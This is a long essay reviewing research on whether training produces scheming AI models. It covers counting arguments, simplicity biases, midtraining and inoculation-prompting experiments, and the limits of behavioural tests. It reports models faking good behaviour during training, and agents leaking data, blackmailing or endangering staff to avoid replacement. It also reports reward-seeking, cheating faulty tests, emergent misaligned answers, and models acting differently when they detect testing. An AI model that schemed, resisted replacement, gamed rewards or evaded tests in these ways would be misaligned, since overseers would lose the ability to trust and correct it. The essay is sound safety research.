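In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a counting argument.

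Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training episode. The model could get full reward because it wants those coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. But a model with almost any long-term goal could also get full reward, by collecting coins for now so that the developers keep it and give it more influence. Such a model is called a schemer. Far more goals could lead a model to scheme than to collect coins for one of the other reasons, so, other things equal, we should expect a schemer.

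Scheming is harder to identify from training data than the goals learned in the coin and cheese experiments. In the cheese experiment, developers could move the cheese, and a mouse that ran for the corner would lose reward. A competent schemer that understood its training would go to the cheese wherever they put it, so every training situation would be ambiguous, including those designed to tell its goal from the intended one. Hubinger adds that once a model is in this state, its long-term goal no longer affects its performance, so gradient descent puts no further pressure on that goal to change.

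Carlsmith has doubts about the step from "more numerous" to "more likely", which assumes that training is about equally likely to pick any individual model. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts are not cars, yet factories build cars. Training might easily overcome even a very large imbalance. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would make up the difference, and a large training run has many more than that. But this works only if training favors non-schemers for some reason, such as the extra computation that scheming takes.

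Carlsmith settles on a weaker version, the "hazy" counting argument, which he admits is unprincipled. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a good reason why training would avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves significant weight.

### The reply from generalisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training problems can answer each remaining problem with any of the 19,999 sums. Such a function chosen at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but real networks trained this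 way do get new problems right.

Ordinary training finds networks that generalise well, even though the same networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks were near-perfect in training and no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were usually close to those of networks that generalise well.

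Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The principle works for a die if the outcomes are its six faces, but not if they are all the angles at which it could come to rest, because dice almost never balance on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

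Their example refutes any argument that treats all fitting functions as equally likely, but it doesn't support their figure of 0.1%. The new addition problems are of the same kind as the training problems, and more data of that kind would rule out the functions that fail on them. Proxy goals also succeed on new problems of the same kind, so more such data wouldn't rule them out. The agents that ran past the coin, for example, succeeded whenever it was in its usual place.

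### What to count

Critics of the essay also replied that it wrongly counts functions. Training searches over parameter settings, and many settings can produce the same function.

Suppose a network has 100 bits of parameters. Storing the training answers in a lookup table takes 60 bits, and a rule that generates them takes 20. The table leaves 40 bits to specify what the network does on new problems, so 2⁴⁰ parameter settings memorise the answers, and each computes a different function. The rule leaves 80 bits that have no effect on the output, so 2⁸⁰ settings follow the rule, and all compute the same function. Functions that memorise the answers therefore outnumber the rule by 2⁴⁰ to 1, even though 2⁴⁰ times as many settings follow the rule as memorise the answers.

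In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested whether real networks are like this. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express nearly all of them. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings, without any training, and recorded which function each produced.

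Some functions came up many times, although a sample of that size would almost never contain the same function twice if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the most likely function is an estimated 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least likely one. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of outputs. A theoretical bound predicts this pattern, because under it the highest probability a function can have falls exponentially as its complexity rises. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar relationship in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

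Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, yet random parameters favour the simple ones. The same network generalised badly when the researchers trained it on a complex function. To extend the result from random parameters to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues have to assume that gradient descent is roughly equally likely to reach any of the parameter settings that fit the data. They call this assumption informal, and the comparison by Mingard and colleagues is the main support for it here.

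The counting argument survives the addition example if it counts parameter settings, but nobody knows how to do that count for goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the situation to Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle has no right answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

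One commenter replied that the choice of how to count goals hardly matters for AI, since friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of counting that doesn't build them in. The author answered that the commenter was only counting ways of counting, and that a selection process can make rare things common. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs, but evolution produced legs many times. I think the commenter has a point about networks with random parameters, but the author has the stronger argument about trained ones, because developers put a lot of specific information into training.

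### Simplicity and the intended goal

A bias towards simple functions would favour the intended goal if that goal were the simplest one that fits the training data, but there is no general reason why it should be. How simple a goal is for a network depends on how the network's input represents the world, as with the maze agents that relied on a single colour channel and the mouse whose input contained six copies of the dish's position.

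Some people expect simplicity to favour schemers, since almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming and training could settle on a very simple one. Carlsmith tries to estimate how much a simpler goal would reduce the number of parameters a model needs. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. Even that overstates the reduction, because a schemer also needs a concept of honesty in order to fake being honest. A simpler goal reduces only the parameters needed to point to one concept instead of another. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an average pointer needs no more than 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit the reduction is at most about 50 parameters in a trillion.

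Whether a 50-bit difference in simplicity matters depends on how simplicity affects which goal training selects. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, a saving of 50 bits is negligible. But if each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, as it does in priors based on program length, 50 bits shift the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A Bayesian learner could overcome even that with 12 examples that each favored the more complex goal by 19 to 1. If one of the goals belongs to a competent schemer, though, training contains no examples that distinguish the two, so the prior odds would not change.

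Carlsmith also notes that if training selected strongly for simple goals and for nothing else, it might produce a model with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never come up in training. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to what they were trained on. But if prominence in training makes a goal easier to learn, that also makes the intended goal easier to learn.

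Belrose and Pope think that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. Scheming also seems to need long chains of reasoning, which they expect to be hard to fit into networks that behave like collections of shallower networks. They suggest both arguments only briefly, and the second is weaker for models that can reason at length in text before they act.

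### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines fit and prior in one framework. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence the model's actions in some contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. To predict which patterns will drive a trained model's behaviour, we estimate how much each pattern would be strengthened by the behaviour it causes, then adjust for everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others.

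The essay's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

| Motivation | What the agent wants | What might favour it | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or to keep its influence over the model's behaviour | One motive works in every context, with less reasoning than scheming needs | Probably keeps doing whatever would be rewarded |
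| Scheming | Something in the long run, for which it needs influence later | One motive works in every context, and very many goals would do | Tries to gain long-term power |
| A kludge, or patchwork of motives | To pass tests, exploit faulty tests and please the reward model | Habits tied to a context are fast | Depends on the patchwork |

The table leaves out the intended motivation because the reward in the example is flawed. An agent that wanted only to write correct code would lose points whenever a test case was wrong. Training could still produce this motivation, since it rarely finds the behaviour with the highest reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheating that would have increased their reward, so they stay closer to what they learned in pretraining.

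The considerations in the third column conflict, and nobody has measured their strength, so the framework does little to predict which motivation training will select beyond listing the candidates. It is more useful for showing what a change in training would do. For instance, correcting the faulty tests would remove a disadvantage of the intended motivation but would not make a schemer less fit.

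The essay compares its two parts to Bayesian updating, except that only some of the priors, such as the pull of pretraining, fade as reinforcement learning continues. The framework is also of little use if training is strongly path-dependent. For example, an agent that is caught and penalised for a trick early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the original essay left out how models might change their own motivations by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence.

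### Models without a single goal

A network may be a kludge of several drives, with no single goal to identify. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* contrasts two AI systems that both seem to care about making people happy. One has a slightly wrong concept of happiness, and once it is powerful enough it keeps everyone drugged. The other has several drives, such as wanting energy and memory, but never aimed at happiness. The balance of its drives happened to produce helpful behaviour in training, but not afterwards. Some commenters saw no real difference, since both systems have the wrong goal.

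Knowing all of an agent's drives can be insufficient to predict its behaviour, because training data may not determine how much weight each drive has. Suppose an agent's choices depend on w₁ × happiness + w₂ × energy, and every action in training produces equal amounts of both. Then only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects its behaviour in training. An agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 acts exactly like one with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 until they find a way to get energy without making anyone happy.

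Belrose and Pope go further and reject the idea that a network has a true goal underneath its behaviour. They argue that a network learns many habits, triggered by different contexts, which people may or may not find convenient to summarise as a goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the puzzle of whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or small black dots. Where frogs live, the two nearly always coincide, so evolution could not have selected for one over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog wants, and that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

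That is a fair answer to Fodor, but it doesn't solve the developers' problem, which concerns situations that training did not cover. Someone can flick a black pellet past the frog and see whether it snaps. If it does, "black dots" predicts its behaviour better than "flies", whatever is or isn't represented in its head. A learned objective in this behavioural sense doesn't require an inner goal. Belrose later wrote that the essay was not meant to deny that goals describe some AI systems well.

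How much a patchwork of goals matters depends on how many contexts can have their own goal. If there are two possible goals and ten kinds of context, and the model has the same goal in all of them, one situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour is enough to identify it. If the goal can differ between contexts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing five contexts still leaves 32. In the extreme case, where every situation can have its own goal, we can describe any behaviour this way, so the description predicts nothing new.

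Real models seem to fall in between. The essay on behavioural selection mentions a model studied by Anthropic researchers that cared about cheating its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chats. The essay also suggests that motives will become more general as training gets more varied, because a patchwork has no habit for a new kind of task, so training on that task strengthens whatever motives already work across many tasks. However, if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each may be enough. The maze agents that Brown and Young tested were at the consistent end, but they were small networks with a narrow task.

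## Fine-tuning experiments in which earlier training decides between two goals

The cheese examples come from an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same cheese preferences. One copy came to favour cheap things in general, and the other came to favour American things. The copies differed only in the text they had been trained on before fine-tuning.

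These experiments keep the ambiguous examples fixed and vary something that could act as the model's prior. This can be the documents the model is trained on before fine-tuning, or the context that comes with each example, such as an instruction at the top of the conversation. Researchers then test the model in situations where the two goals would lead to different behaviour. If its behaviour there changes with the documents, the examples alone did not determine the goal. Changing the random seed can also show this, but choosing the documents also lets researchers check whether the goal changes in the direction they intended.

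### Two values from the same cheese preferences

Li and colleagues used midtraining, which is further training on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of behaviour. They wrote two versions of a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave. One version explained the cheese preferences by a commitment to affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained two copies of the model, each on a large set of artificial documents discussing a different version, and fine-tuned both on the cheese examples.

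The first copy came to prefer more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed these preferences less strongly.

Documents that praise affordability might make a model like cheap things directly, without affecting what it learns from the cheese training. To separate this direct effect from a change in what the cheese training teaches, we need four models: one with both kinds of training, one with only the documents, one with only the cheese training, and one with neither. Suppose the model with both picks the cheaper item 80% of the time, the documents-only model 60%, the cheese-only model 55%, and the model with neither 50%. Adding the separate effects of 10 and 5 points to the 50% baseline gives 65%, so the remaining 15 points come from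 the combination.

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for six models and both values. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The combination added 16 points to Llama's pro-American preferences but nothing to its preference for affordable things, while a Mistral model showed the opposite pattern. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the method and trained each model with a single seed, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. Still, it seems that documents only sometimes change what small models learn from ambiguous examples.

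### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a problem closer to what developers worry about. In the test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Its fine-tuning examples were conversations with one question and one answer, which showed good behaviour in chat but left open what the model would do as an agent facing replacement.

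The documents discussed a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. For comparison, the researchers skipped midtraining for other copies of the model and fine-tuned them on conversations that included written-out reasoning.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
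| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, the advantage over the comparison method was large for Qwen2.5 (3% against 48%) but small for Qwen3 (11% against 14%). Li and colleagues found that the comparison method caught up on Qwen3 with enough fine-tuning examples (they tried up to 80,000). By then, both methods had brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference.

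Giving reasons in the spec also helped. After training on a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead, for the same total length, cut it to 12%.

### Profit or the charter

The most detailed test so far uses a fictional sea-trading business, which Baines and colleagues invented so that models would have few associations with it from pretraining. The model assigns crews to voyages. It can pick the cheapest crew, which maximises profit, or the crew required by a charter that never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew is eligible if it is skilled enough, holds any specialty the voyage needs and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the eligible crew with the fewest voyages that year,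 and further rules break ties.

One training example is a five-day voyage of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors. Only a crew called Kest has enough skill, so the charter requires Kest. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next crew, so the example is ambiguous between following the charter and maximising profit. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the charter would still require Kest, but the other crew would be more profitable.

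The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (fragments of text). The text for one copy was about dispatchers who follow the charter, the text for another was about dispatchers who maximise profit, and the text for a third was unrelated. They then trained each copy on 8,192 assignments. In one version of the experiment, all the assignments fitted both goals, while in two others, 164 of them (2%) fitted only one. The table shows what the models did when the goals conflicted. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

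| Documents read beforehand | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% charter, 7% profit | 13% charter, 82% profit | 92% charter, 5% profit |
| Unrelated | 37% charter, 55% profit | 5% charter, 92% profit | 77% charter, 9% profit |
| About profit | 5% charter, 92% profit | 0% charter, 62% profit | 38% charter, 46% profit |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents moved the share of charter choices from 5% to 90%. After 164 examples that favoured profit, they moved it only from 0% to 13%. This matches the posterior-odds calculation, in which a few distinguishing examples can outweigh the prior, and CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference. Extending midtraining from 190 million to a billion tokens, so that the model read more about the charter, raised the share after the profit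 examples only from 13% to 17%.

The documents kept more of their influence in the other direction. Baines and colleagues describe the 2% as reversing the preference either way, but the model trained on documents about profit still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's. It followed the charter only 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the model trained on unrelated documents. The model trained on unrelated documents already leaned towards profit after ambiguous examples, so the profit examples may have reinforced an existing tendency.

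The total was always 8,192 examples, so it is hard to tell whether the number 164 or the share of 2% mattered. The way gradient descent works suggests it was the share, in which case 164 examples might have much less effect among a million ambiguous ones. Most of the results also come from a single training run. The pattern was similar in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but midtraining had no effect on one with 4 billion.

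The conflicting examples also made price matter more. After training on only ambiguous examples, the model that had read about the charter kept choosing the charter's crew even when that crew cost much more than the cheapest. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, it chose that crew less often as the extra cost rose. This behaviour looks more like a compromise that gives some weight to both the charter and profit than like the pursuit of either goal alone.

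In conversation, the model that had seen the profit examples answered questions about the charter, recited its rules and favoured rule-following over profit about as much as the copy that had seen only ambiguous examples. None of the 164 examples involved talking about the charter, so they may not have changed that part of what the model had learned earlier. A similar Gemma model did not follow the charter much more when a reminder mentioned it by name. It did so only when the researchers put the full list of rules in the prompt.

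Baines and colleagues found a more gradual version of this effect in the test where an agent faces replacement. They swapped some of the good fine-tuning answers for ones that went against the spec. For Qwen2.5, swapping 2% of the answers raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. At 20%, the midtrained model took harmful actions 67% of the time, about as often as before any of this training. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the answers were swapped. A few conflicting examples can therefore weaken the effect of midtraining without removing it, and the share needed to remove it varies between models.

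### Rules that the examples never covered

If a prior matters most where the data provide no evidence, midtraining should help most with behaviour that fine-tuning never demonstrates. Baines and colleagues tested this with two of the charter's seven rules, the weekly limit on voyages and one of the tie-breaking rules. All the fine-tuning examples now followed the charter, even where it conflicted with profit, but these two rules never determined the answer.

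Models learned the other five rules almost perfectly, whatever they had read. On the two missing rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For the larger Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced documents that worked through cases involving these rules with documents that only described the rules. So part of the apparent learning from descriptions may come from examples in the documents. Similarly, after ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the charter 65% of the time if its documents had included worked cases, 37% if they had not, and 22% if it had read unrelated text.

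Leaving a behaviour out of fine-tuning can even weaken it. In a second setting, the researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, midtrained models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on programs that used only half of its special features. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used the other features in 75% of the problems that called for them, but after 1,024 fine-tuning examples this fell to 50%. The absence of those features from the fine-tuning programs may have acted as weak evidence against using them.

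The training method also matters. Baines and colleagues repeated the ambiguous crew assignments with reinforcement learning, using another Gemma model that answered without reasoning first. Reading about the charter raised charter choices by only 8 points, compared with 34 under supervised fine-tuning (or 20, according to the paper's full results). Whatever they had read, the models came to favour profit by a small majority, although both goals earned the same reward in training. When the model reasoned before answering, it often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

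### Tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have tried midtraining on models closer to their products. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, with fictional scenarios in which AI systems chose to behave well. Another trained on similar documents in which they behaved badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

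On multiple-choice questions about the scenarios behind the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety. On most chat tests, the copy that had read about good behaviour and the copy that had read about bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On tests of agents, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour may make the subject more salient, so that a model learns good behaviour more efficiently from later training. It also warns that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that other kinds of document might work better.

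Two months later, Anthropic reported more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. This reduced blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a small Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

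The same work shows that training on refusals can be much more effective when they include more ethical reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system refused to do something unethical, in situations much like the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they instead used new refusals in which the system discussed ethics and values more actively, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A model could refuse without explanation for many reasons, including that it overlooked the opportunity to misbehave. An explanation narrows the possible motives, though a competent schemer could write the same one.

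In the most efficient examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, a situation nothing like the test. Three million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of explained refusals. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which is some evidence that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

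### Why the results differ

| Experiments | Documents | Later training | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec and the reasons for it | Conversations that follow the spec | Yes, in tests of agents |
| Baines and colleagues | Accounts of dispatchers, many with worked cases | Assignments that fit both goals, or mostly do | Yes with ambiguous examples, much less with 2% against it |
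| OpenAI | Fictional scenarios about AI systems | Mathematics and coding, without safety training | Only on questions close to the documents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | Chat examples, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Yes |

Later training probably explains part of the disagreement. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and at Anthropic, later training reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so nothing reinforced the documents in its experiment. Its reasoning training also changed behaviour by itself, since scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, whichever documents the model had been trained on. Training data that contain no examples relevant to a goal can therefore still change the model's behaviour.

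The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's were about AI systems in general, and a model may learn how AI characters behave without applying this to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

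No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is tentative. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. This agrees with the negative results, in which documents about the charter did not outweigh examples that favoured profit. Baines and colleagues tested public methods, and they say that developers of frontier models probably have better ones.

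### The same code for a different reason

Researchers can also leave the earlier training alone and change the context of the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

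Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear. They therefore suspect that the effect of fine-tuning depends on both the content of the answers and the intent the model infers behind them.

Suppose a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary coding request with insecure code 90% of the time and a helpful one would do so 1% of the time. Each example of insecure code then favours malice by a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would supply it, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the example gives almost no evidence about motive. The examples with ordinary requests also fit a third possibility, an assistant that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless. The model's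 inductive bias must therefore explain why fine-tuning so often produces broad malice instead.

This is weaker evidence about goals than the crew assignments are. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so the context may be changing something more like the character the model plays than its goals.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this effect into a method. During fine-tuning, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they remove it when they use the model. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in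 English but still often used capitals.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked similarly for insecure code. The fine-tuned model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Tan and colleagues think that such an instruction makes the examples less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior more broadly.

The instruction has to mean something to the model. A meaningless string of characters did not prevent the misalignment, and neither did a similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to use capitals when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations. Earlier training can therefore determine how an instruction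 affects later training. Even a meaningful instruction may be too weak. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions tested often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

### Where the behaviour comes back

In the inoculated training data, the bad behaviour always appears with the instruction to be evil. This fits a model that misbehaves only when given that instruction, but also one that misbehaves whenever a prompt roughly resembles the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested which prompts trigger the misbehaviour.

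The researchers first tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for educational purposes. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers wrapped the questions in text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that text. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

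Inoculated models had the same weakness. After training with an instruction to be evil, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Another experiment trained models on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The models almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction, but often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that the instruction's wording mattered more than its meaning. The results varied widely between seeds, and models trained with a different added instruction made the claim much less often under instructions not used in training.

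Some kinds of training reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. Training on its own answers produced 11.6% misalignment under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% for the other model's answers, and no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Both findings are relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs and often reasons before answering, but neither change eliminated the problem.

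O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) combined the two approaches. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave in the context marked by that token but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the instructions, and tested it without the token. Midtraining reduced risky advice from 49% to 21% and broader misbehaviour from 41% to 17%, compared with a model that had the same instructions but no midtraining. The midtrained model still learned harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German.

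Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the new method on risky advice and about as well on broader misbehaviour. The new method worked inconsistently in a smaller model and only partly in a larger one, and using more than 300 million tokens of documents made it less effective. Documents that linked the token to baking instead of misbehaviour also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect does not depend on what the token means.

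Here too, the behaviour appeared outside its intended context. When O'Brien and colleagues told the model that it was "in quarantine mode", risky advice rose from 21% to 51%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a new token as the whole instruction during fine-tuning and deletes it from the model before release, so that nobody can use the token to bring the behaviour back. But the prompt about quarantine mode increased risky advice without containing the special token, so deleting the token would not have prevented that increase.

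## Tests that try to tell apart goals in a finished model

Suppose a developer has trained a coding agent and wants to know what goal it learned. In every test, the agent writes working code and reports its results honestly. An agent that shares its developers' goals would do that. So would a reward-seeker, whose goal is a high score from its grader (the automated process that scores its work), because the grader in these tests gives high scores for working code and honest reports. The two agents act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

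More tests of the usual kind don't tell these goals apart, because a reward-seeker that works out what the grader is looking for does well on any new task that the developer grades correctly, and so does a competent schemer. Asking the agent about its goals isn't much better. It may expect a grader to score the answer, and a model's answers in conversation can differ from its actions, as with the model that still recited the charter's rules after it started assigning crews for profit.

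### What a passed test can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem. Each hypothesis about a model's goal implies a policy, which may depend on any sign that someone is testing the model. The theorem assumes that

- the tests cover only finitely many of the interactions the model could have,
- some of the candidate hypotheses describe models that respond to signs of testing, and
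- two of the candidates lead to the same behaviour throughout the tests but to different behaviour elsewhere.

Those two candidates produce the same behavior in the tests. If a model passes, the developer learns that it behaves well when tested, but not whether it behaves well in other situations.

The proof is short because the last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Any finite set of tests leaves out some situations, and even a model that never detected a test could act differently in those situations. Signs of testing make the problem worse because a model can respond to a format that the tests share, and adding a thousand new questions in the same format doesn't help.

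Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross lava on a bridge. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails, but in use it has them only half the time. One version always takes the safe path. Another takes it only when there are plenty of guardrails, and otherwise tries a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, no detectable difference. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. The tests also could not distinguish the second version from an agent whose goal is to cross safely but which can't find its way without guardrails, so they can't show whether a failure in use would come from a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

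Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates that a real language model can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, though not how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

How much a model's behaviour can change between tests and real use depends on how well it can tell them apart. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, when tests and real use are equally likely. The probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I). If the model's only clue is a signal that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the signal is right 90% of the time, I is about 0.37 and the difference is at most 86 points.

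Developers can therefore limit the damage without knowing the model's goal, by making tests harder to recognise. But this is hard to turn into a guarantee. I includes every difference between tests and real use, even a difference in subject matter, and a developer who finds no sign of testing may have overlooked one that the model can detect. Even if I were limited to 10 points, a model that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in a tenth of its real uses.

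Behavioural tests are still useful, as Santos-Grueiro stresses. They find concrete failures and filter out clearly incompetent systems. A failed test rules out every hypothesis under which the model would have passed. Good behaviour does not suggest deception either, since a model with the intended goal would also behave well.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can create a distinguishing situation by changing the model's beliefs while keeping the task the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI in July 2026, uses this method and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Worst-case bounds on an agent's behaviour are wide partly because the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs, but in this test the experimenter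 sets the relevant ones.

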